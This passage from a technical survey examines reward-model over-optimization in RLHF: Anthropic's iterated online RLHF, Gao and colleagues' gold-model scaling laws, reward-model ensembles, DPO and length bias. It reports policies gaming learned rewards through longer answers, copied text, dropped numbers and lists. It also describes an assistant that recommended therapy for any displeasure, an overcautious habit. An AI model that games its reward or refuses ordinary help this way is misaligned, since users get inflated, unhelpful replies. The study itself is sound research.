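A gap between scores and votes therefore doesn't by itself prove exploitation. A developer who saw only the naive prediction might strengthen the KL penalty to close a gap that came partly from the choice of prompts. To check whether the policy exploited the reward model, the developer needs people and the reward model to assess the same pairs of replies, from both the starting and trained policies. Voters' standards can also change over time. Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the team suspected that workers who had grown used to better models might expect more. Elo scores collected months apart may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

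### Scoring the policy with a second reward model

The team also ran the cheaper test outlined earlier, in which a second reward model scores the policy. They split the preference data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. Scores from two reward models have no common zero, so the team subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples before comparing them. The scores diverged only after about 150,000 training samples.

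This test detects errors caused by how the comparisons happened to be split between the two halves. Suppose replies ending in a question won unusually often in one half by chance. The reward model fitted to that half might overrate them, and the policy would then learn to end every reply with a question. The other reward model would not score those replies as highly.

Like any check with a second reward model, this test misses errors that both models share, and Anthropic's team called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves of the data under the same instructions, and most of the replies came from the same few models. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Both reward models could learn to score such links highly, and the split would not reveal the problem. New votes from the same crowdworkers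 would not reveal it either, because these raters do prefer the trait.

Lambert's course slides, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, present this test as Anthropic's way of measuring over-optimization, which they distinguish from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy scores higher on the reward model, even on held-out prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want. By that distinction, splitting the data catches the part of the problem that resembles overfitting, but it can't show that both reward models no longer match what people want.

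The team also capped replies at 32 tokens in these experiments, compared with 128 elsewhere in the project, so a policy could not become long-winded. Agreement between the two reward models under that cap is weak evidence about traits that need longer replies to appear.

### Too many referrals to therapy

An earlier version of the assistant often gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team attributed this to training that over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. As evidence, they showed that the policy's scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies were at the extreme upper end of those in the preference data, while its scores on ordinary requests for help were within the normal range.

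The gap in the data came from how the team collected it. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more* harmful of two replies, which became the next step of the conversation. The data covered bad replies thoroughly but had almost no examples of good refusals after the first turn. A short refusal or a referral to a professional was enough for a high score.

This points towards policy exploitation, since the trait grew where the data were thin, but the evidence comes entirely from the reward model's scores. Crowdworkers may also have considered such replies the least harmful available. In that case, the reward model was right about harmlessness, and the habit spread from provocative prompts to innocent ones. When the team increased the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, the habit weakened but did not disappear, which fits this second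 explanation. Telling the two explanations apart would require new human votes on the same answers with and without the referral, collected separately for provocative and ordinary prompts. The team planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future, which would have filled the gap in the data.

### Votes on the newest policy

Anthropic's main fix was to collect new human comparisons and retrain in repeated rounds, which it called iterated online RLHF. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team had crowdworkers compare replies from its newest policies, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Each round started from the initial policy, not from the previous round's. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so the team kept the data varied by having crowdworkers talk to snapshots from several rounds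 during the same period.

The procedure also works as a diagnosis, because crowdworkers' choices between two snapshots serve as both training data and an evaluation of the snapshots. If those choices contradict the old reward model's predictions, the developer learns where the model was wrong.

The final helpfulness data had three parts. The base set held 44,000 comparisons of replies, mostly from the starting policy. Another 52,000 comparisons came from best-of-n selection, which the paper calls rejection sampling, usually with n = 16. The last 22,000, the online set, came from the iterated policies. The final reward model, trained on all three sets, picked the same reply as the crowdworker in 74% of held-out base pairs, 70% of rejection-sampled pairs and 67% of online pairs.

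The team read the decline as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart, and expected training on such comparisons to help. That reading is plausible, because even a perfect reward model agrees with noisy raters less often when the replies are closer in quality. If every pair in a set differed by the same amount, 74% agreement would correspond to a difference of 1.05 in rater utility and 67% to a difference of 0.71. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the differences shrank or the reward model's errors grew. To find out, the developer has to check whether replies with a predicted 67% chance of winning do win 67% of the time.

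Crowdworkers preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison using identical settings and helpfulness data only. They trained one policy with about 44,000 base comparisons and another with about 15,000 each of base, rejection-sampled and online comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the kind of comparison mattered, not just the number. The online data may not be the only cause, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed between the two runs, because the team drew them partly from each run's own comparisons. The result concerns overall preference, so it doesn't show whether any particular trait shrank after the new votes, which is the evidence needed to trace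 that trait's source.

The limits of repeated rounds are easier to study with a simulated rater, because its votes are cheap. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but gains faded after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Anthropic's approach of keeping all the old data and restarting from the starting policy worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's result did not recover once they had over-optimized. Relabelling is therefore a more reliable way to diagnose a trait if training restarts each round. Otherwise, a habit left over from the first round may look like a preference that survived the new votes.

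### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Few developers can afford to collect new votes every week, so they usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on existing comparisons. Two groups tested that practice in 2024. Wen, Lou and colleagues found in simulated experiments that accuracy only partly predicts policy quality, and they also looked for a better test. Taking the test replies from the model about to be trained did not consistently help. Those replies came from the model before reinforcement learning, so this result does not count against judging the trained policy's outputs. Testing with five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with policy quality under reinforcement learning slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

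Anthropic also found that under best-of-n selection, a reward model's accuracy on one type of prompt best predicted the results on that same type. This pattern broke down under reinforcement learning, perhaps because training on one type of prompt changes the replies to others. As best-of-n selection grew stronger, quality hardly fell with some reward models but dropped markedly with others of similar accuracy. Anthropic calculated that if a reward model's errors were just random noise, its accuracy would determine how much quality optimization loses, so the models' errors must differ in kind as well as in size.

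Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people instead of a simulated rater. They had nine reward models each score 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, all from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They turned each reward model's scores into preference data and trained a policy directly on it. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

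The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the site's Elo-type scale, against 1178 for the starting model, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences were too small to show that they were worse. So a reward model can rank well on standard benchmarks and still produce no improvement that users notice. Policies trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, the main benchmark for reward models at the time, tended to get lower scores from users.

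The best predictor of users' votes was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier human comparisons from the same website. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final results, but with only nine policies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the votes somewhat better than its average accuracy did, and Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Their training method gave little opportunity for that, because the policies learned only from a fixed set of the starting model's replies. The results help developers choose among reward models, but they don't show how much each reward model overrated the policy it produced, since that requires a predicted win rate to compare with the votes.

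Some newer work uses only part of Anthropic's design. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared its reward models with human choices on held-out pairs, but used benchmarks to assess the policies trained against them. Its largest reward model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared snapshots from different points in training and computed Elo scores, as Anthropic did, but used GPT-4o's judgments instead of human votes.

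*CHARM* (2025) comes closer to the original comparison, setting the average scores that reward models give various chat models against those models' Elo scores from Chatbot Arena users. The two broadly agree, but the reward models overrate some chat models, sometimes placing them above much stronger ones. The overrated models had all been through preference optimization, as one would expect if such training teaches models to write replies that reward models overrate. But the reward scores come from replies to AlpacaEval, a fixed set of test prompts, while the Arena votes come from replies to users' own prompts. Anthropic found, in an appendix, that a similar mismatch explained much of its own gap. Part of the overrating in *CHARM* may therefore come from the prompts, and measuring how much would require reward scores for the same replies that Arena users judged.

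## A simulated rater: what optimizing too hard looks like

Noisy votes, different prompts and changing crowdworkers all contributed to the gap between scores and votes in Anthropic's comparison, and nobody could fully separate their effects. Researchers can avoid these complications by replacing the raters with a model, because they then know its rating of every output at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI.

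### A reward model in the rater's place

Their simulated rater was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and which they called the gold model. It scored pairs of responses that the policy had written to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score always counted as preferred. The team generated 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the rest, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They called these proxies because each stood in for the gold model as an ordinary reward model stands in for people. Finally, they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

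In this setting, the gold scores are the rater utilities. If responses with some trait have higher gold scores than responses without it, the simulated rater prefers the trait, and any credit the proxy gives the trait beyond that difference is an error. Researchers don't have to infer preferences from a limited number of noisy choices, so they can't confuse a faithful preference with a reward model's mistake.

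### The fitted curves

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They found that one simple formula fitted the gold score under each method:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

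reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The gain is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, in units of the gold scores' standard deviation. The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but β already stands for optimization pressure here.)

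For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.2, and a proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| n | KL | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
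| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

Choosing among 16 responses gives 79% of the greatest possible gain. Going from 1,400 responses to 60,000 raises the proxy score by 0.8 but lowers the gold score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the result well when they then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48 (a KL of about 20), and the gain there is 1.79. At twice that distance, the gain is down to 1.10. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

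Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization across methods. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Under reinforcement learning, a hardly changed, so the peak's position depended on b. They plotted the coefficients without giving their values, but the formula can be applied to the invented example, where lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to a KL of 106 and raises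 the gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. On a test loss where guessing scores 0.693 and lower is better, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of how each reached that loss. With human raters, however, Anthropic found that reward models of similar accuracy lost very different amounts of quality under strong selection.

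Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the two peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The more capable policy therefore exploited the proxy's errors no more than the smaller one did. The experiment covered only two sizes, so larger policies may behave differently.

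At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The team set it to zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that the finding might depend on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, a stronger penalty limits exploitation only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

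### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

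K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses in the model that could answer a given prompt.

In the formula, the gain depends on the smaller of two limits, one set by the data and the other by the KL budget. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, so the data can at most identify the best of those. Picking the best of n responses requires a KL of roughly log n, so a KL budget of K allows a choice among about e^K responses. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows more slowly, they waste data, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimizing.

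The upper limit rises slowly with more data. Even if every response suited every prompt (p = 1), increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, recording the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached with each proxy for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The two logarithmic rules therefore fit that proxy's results almost equally well. The pattern held when the labels were noisy enough to disagree with the gold scores in a third of pairs, and when the team replaced best-of-n with the idealized solution described earlier, which weights each response by e^(βr).

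Their theory also helps explain why the gold score falls. In their proof, the proxy gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons. Responses that no comparison covers get an average score, so optimization doesn't favor them. As optimization pressure increases, the gain in gold score levels off but never falls. A real reward model also has to score responses unlike any in its data, and nothing makes it give them an average score. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from high scores that the data don't justify.

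The rule covers only comparisons that developers choose without knowing which responses will score well, so it excludes new comparisons of the trained policy's own outputs, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave that case and tests on human preferences to future work.

### Sorting the causes

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used an existing classification of the law's forms to interpret their curves. The last column relates each form to the sources of a trait.

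| Form | What goes wrong | Where it appears in the curves | Closest source of a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, and selection favours lucky noise | The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score (coefficient a) | None, because pure noise favours no trait |
| Causal | The proxy credits a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | Much the same as regressional | Reward model misgeneralization |
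| Extremal | The link between proxy and gold scores weakens outside the training data | The gold score bends down and falls (mostly coefficient b) | Policy exploitation |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | Not expected with models this weak | Policy exploitation, in a deliberate form |

If gold scores and random noise both follow bell curves, the noise alone can't make the gold score fall. Each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2, that is 0.83 points, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. The observed fall must therefore come from scores or noise that don't follow bell curves, for example noise with heavier tails, or from another kind of error, such as extremal error.

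In the invented example, the gold gain at n = 4 is 0.29 below the proxy gain, with a accounting for 0.16 of the shortfall and b for 0.13. At n = 1,400, the shortfall is 1.75, and b accounts for 1.25 of it. A developer who measured only at low pressure would therefore see mostly noise and misgeneralization, while one who measured near the peak would see mostly exploitation.

This reading of b is an expectation, since the team did not test which kind of error caused the fall. Misgeneralization could have contributed to the fall. If the simulated rater slightly penalized long answers and the proxy rewarded them, the error would already be visible on the starting policy's ordinary responses, and the damage would grow as answers got longer. The team could have checked for this by grouping the starting policy's responses by trait and comparing the two models' average scores for each group.

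Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate what repeated relabelling should achieve. If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds and fits a new proxy before each one, the gold gain rises by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay constant and the distances add up. Relabelling recovers some of the loss from b but none of the loss from a, which agrees with the earlier point that new labels reduce exploitation more reliably than misgeneralization. The formula implies that extra rounds always help, but the gains in Wolf and colleagues' simulation faded after about three. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the rounds became too short.

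### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for training a policy directly on preference data. A policy trained this way implies a score for each response, proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Rafailov and colleagues found the rise and fall under DPO and under two variants with different loss functions. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced gold scores. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula.

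The fall is odd because these methods never score new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. DPO can fit these data perfectly by giving A and B a probability of 50% each, or by giving C, which was never compared, a probability of 100%. The data fix only the ratio between A and B, so training can move probability to C without increasing the loss. The team confirmed this in a small artificial task, where all three methods moved a large share of probability to sequences outside the data.

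The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately and relied more on length than the larger ones did. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization, so length was not the only trait involved.

Unlike the gold-model experiments, these used different raters for training and evaluation. People chose the preferred summaries, but GPT-4 judged the results. A fall in the win rate may therefore partly reflect traits that the human raters liked and GPT-4 did not. Those traits would count as faithful rater preference.

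### Would people's approval fall as well?

A gold model is itself a reward model, with errors of its own. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000 it chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. This one riddle doesn't follow the average trend, but a person who knew the answer would not have ranked the pothole above the sponge.

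People's approval could fall earlier or later than the gold score. It would fall earlier if the gold model and the proxy made the same mistakes, because the gold score would keep rising as the policy exploited them. Gao and colleagues list such correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real raters. Approval would fall later if the gold model underrated unusual responses that people like. Approval did not fall among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who strongly preferred later snapshots to the starting policy, though by less than the reward model had predicted.

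Lambert describes a similar shape that recurs in RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while later evaluations peak and then decline. But those evaluations don't necessarily reflect what the original raters would choose. The simulated rater also leaves out human raters' weaknesses, such as getting tired, running out of time and approving answers they would reject on a second look. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design can't capture is the difference between what labellers choose and what they really want.

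### Reward models that agree until the policy moves

Correlated errors are easier to study with many reward models trained on the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 for each task and model size in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then trained each on the preference data five times, again with different seeds.

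The 25 reward models were similarly accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two reward models built on different language models picked the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two built on the same language model.

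Reward models also scored the summaries they chose higher than other reward models did. An average summary scored 0.67, while the one a reward model chose from 64 scored 2.88 on that same model. Other reward models built on the same language model gave it 2.63, and those built on a different one gave it 2.35. Nearly a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from the particular reward model rather than the summary. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Anthropic's test with two halves of the data used reward models with the same initial training, so it may have understated the problem.

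An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them, so that one model's mistake counts for less. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five built on different language models raised it to 90.0%.

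Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it. One set of runs trained a chat policy against reward models with 220 million parameters. With a single reward model, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the larger judge's score from 1.43 to −0.35. With the more varied ensemble, the score peaked at 1.75 and then fell to 1.22.

The choice of judge also affected the result. That larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the others. When the team judged with PaLM-2 instead, a general language model that had not seen those data, measured quality fell more clearly as the policy moved away from its starting point. This supports the worry that a gold model that shares the proxies' errors can make over-optimization look milder than it is.

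### Traits that every reward model credits

Gao and colleagues report averages over all responses, so their curves don't show which trait the optimized policy used to raise its score. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such traits that ensembles failed to stop, because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. Policies trained on Reddit summaries copied about twice as much text from the original post and wrote summaries about twice as long. Policies trained to summarize news articles, with a reward for factual consistency, wrote shorter summaries and dropped numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids errors in them, and the reward did not measure detail.

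In the chat task, the share of replies containing a list rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. A rater preference too slight to show in those rounded figures could explain the rise, so it is not necessarily misgeneralization. The penalty in that run was weak, with a coefficient of 0.05, which corresponds to β = 20 in the idealized solution. If 8% of the starting policy's replies contained lists, a score advantage of just 0.12 would be enough to raise the share to 50%. Raters with that preference would choose the list in 53% of pairs where only one reply had one, so lists would appear in about 8.4% of preferred replies and 7.6% of rejected ones, both of which round to 8%.

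The numbers are therefore consistent with misgeneralization and with a slight rater preference that training amplified. Exploitation is less likely, because one reply in twelve already contained a list, although the trained policy may have written longer or odder lists than any in the data. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to show the raters the trained policy's lists alongside matching prose versions. A gold model could easily make this comparison for a simulated rater, but Gao and colleagues did not break their scores down by trait. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the traits, but they had no rater, human or simulated, to judge the trained policy's replies with and without them.

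## Longer answers

Length is the easiest to study of the traits that ensembles failed to stop, because it can be measured by counting tokens. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF on three sets of preference data and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. Only WebGPT contains choices by human raters, who compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is determined by upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them under a prompt that made it worse, and the other is labeled as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

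| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, the longer answer's advantage corresponds to a difference of only 0.23 in rater utility, yet the trained policy's answers were more than twice as long. This growth doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because the KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.04, which corresponds to β = 25 in the idealized solution. At that β, an advantage of 0.23 multiplies a trait's odds by about 300.

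Noise in raters' choices could explain why the reward model favours longer answers more often than raters do. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlations between score and length over sets of eight answers to the same question. If scores and lengths follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 means that the reward model ranks the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time. Raters chose the longer answer 56% of the time, but they agreed with this reward model on only 61.5% of held-out pairs. If they agree equally often whichever answer it favours, they should choose the longer one in 0.76 × 0.615 + 0.24 × 0.385 = 56% of pairs, which is what they did. The same calculation gives 57% for Stack and 64% for RLCD, both close to the actual rates.

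This estimate is rough because the correlations come from newly generated answers and the accuracies from the preference data. Still, it suggests that on ordinary answers the reward models favoured length about as much as their data did. It doesn't show whether answers were preferred for their length or for something that came with it, such as completeness.

### How much of the reward came from length

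To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The gain on Stack depended less on length, partly because its answers were already close to the 256-token cap before training.

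On WebGPT and Stack, answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few groups contained answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose answers stayed closer to their starting length. For these policies, the share not due to length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD.

The method attributes to length any improvement that usually comes with longer answers. One WebGPT question asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. The starting policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups". The trained policy gave a longer answer that correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong.

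The team also replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each trained policy with its starting policy. Policies trained with ordinary RLHF won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Policies trained with the length formula won 56%, 59% and 64%, so the learned reward models had no clear advantage.

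But the simulated annotators didn't judge answers by length alone. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-formula policy's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged rambling, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by adding detail. Without the penalty, the length-formula policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

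The reward models' average gains of 0.82 to 0.94 predict win rates of 69% to 72%, but ordinary RLHF won 58% to 63% with the simulated annotators. Some shortfall is normal when average scores are converted to win rates, as with Anthropic's assistant. The annotators were also language models that may have had a length bias of their own, so they can't substitute for WebGPT's raters.

### Taking the length signal away

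Singhal and colleagues next tried to remove the length signal at each stage of the pipeline. They balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The results differed across the three datasets.

On WebGPT, balancing the data eliminated the correlation between reward and length but reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had learned little from those raters' choices except length and whatever accompanied it. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting policy, and the simulated annotators preferred it to the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer replies had stopped winning more often, so win rates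 don't explain why that reward model still favored length.

A less direct change worked better on WebGPT. The team added training pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to a different question. The correlation between the reward model's scores and length halved to 0.35, and its accuracy rose slightly. The resulting policy wrote 139 tokens instead of 230, and simulated annotators chose its answers over the ordinary policy's 49% of the time. About 70% of the growth in length had therefore brought no benefit in these comparisons.

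Changes to the reinforcement learning stage also shortened answers, but usually had drawbacks. On WebGPT, a stronger KL penalty cut the average answer to 120 tokens, but the simulated annotators preferred that policy to the ordinary one only 45% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets. None of these changes kept answers as short as the starting policy's.

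Singhal and colleagues traced the bias towards longer answers to the reward models. Over five passes through the data, these models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where the model was wrong. That pattern fits misgeneralization, in which the model learns from a few easy pairs to reward length and then does so everywhere. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

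The objective also matters. A reward model trained on harmlessness data scored shorter replies higher (a correlation of about −0.3), and the replies of the policy trained with it didn't get longer. Reward models therefore don't automatically favor longer replies.

### What people choose when length is controlled

In OpenAI's summarization work, raters preferred the larger RLHF policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time before the correction for length and 65% after it. In rater utility, the correction reduced the policy's lead from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for a little over a quarter of that lead.

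The share associated with length was larger for news articles. Human raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the published summary 5.54, but the three sentences were 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so four-fifths of their lead was associated with length. Longer summaries also scored higher for coverage, so raters may have valued the additional information rather than the length itself.

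Raters' preference for length also depends on what developers ask them. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters had to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments of quality. So some of the preference for longer answers in other datasets may come from instructions that let raters decide how to weigh brevity against coverage.

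Stiennon and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched-pair test. Raters improved summaries with minimal edits, and then other raters and the reward models compared the original and edited versions.

| Edits compared | Other raters chose the edited version | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Edits that shortened the summary | 76.4% | 62.6% |

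The reward model nearly matched the raters on edits in general but fell almost 14 points behind them when an improvement made the summary shorter. Noise in the votes is unlikely to explain this gap, because it would normally make the raters choose the edited version less often than the reward model. These were ordinary summaries that had not been heavily optimized, so the error is misgeneralization. The raters also chose shortening edits less often than other edits, perhaps because they too preferred longer summaries or because those edits improved the summaries less.

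### Lengths that raters rarely saw

Exploitation would show up at lengths beyond those in the preference data. The strongest claim that this happens is in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024). Park and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, while preferred dialogue replies averaged 79.6 and rejected ones 75.7. The trained policies wrote about twice as much. They attribute this to exploitation, partly because the increase is much larger than the difference between preferred and rejected answers.

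That comparison ignores amplification. The earlier formula for weak pressure also works for a quantity such as length, and in that case the average length grows by about β × Cov(length, rater utility). The covariance can be estimated from the preference data. When preferences are weak, the chance that a rater picks an answer is about 1/2 plus a quarter of its utility advantage. Averaging over pairs then makes the covariance equal to the difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers. So if the reward is faithful,

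growth in average length ≈ β × (average preferred length − average rejected length)

Park and colleagues used KL coefficients of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to β = 2, 10 and 20. The formula predicts that summaries grow by 5, 27 and 54 tokens, and dialogue replies by 8, 39 and 78. At β = 20, replies would double in length and summaries would more than double. The prediction holds at such high values of β only if lengths and utilities follow bell curves and longer answers keep gaining utility at the same rate. Even so, it shows that a difference of three or four tokens in the data can double the length of the output without any exploitation.

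Their other evidence comes from the score that a DPO policy implies for each answer. This score had little or no correlation with length on answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' own answers. At first sight, this is the pattern we would expect from exploitation.

But part of that correlation follows from how DPO defines the score. For each token, DPO takes the logarithm of the factor by which training changed that token's probability. The score is the sum of these logarithms times the KL coefficient. The logarithm is positive on average for tokens that the trained policy chooses, so the sum tends to grow with each token. If each token added 0.05 on average, a 100-token answer would score 5 and a 200-token answer 10 before multiplying by the coefficient, even if the policy had learned nothing about length.

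The preference data also covered long replies better than long summaries. Dialogue replies vary so much in length that a reply twice the average length is only about one standard deviation above the mean, while a summary twice the average length is nearly three. Policy exploitation is therefore more plausible for summaries.

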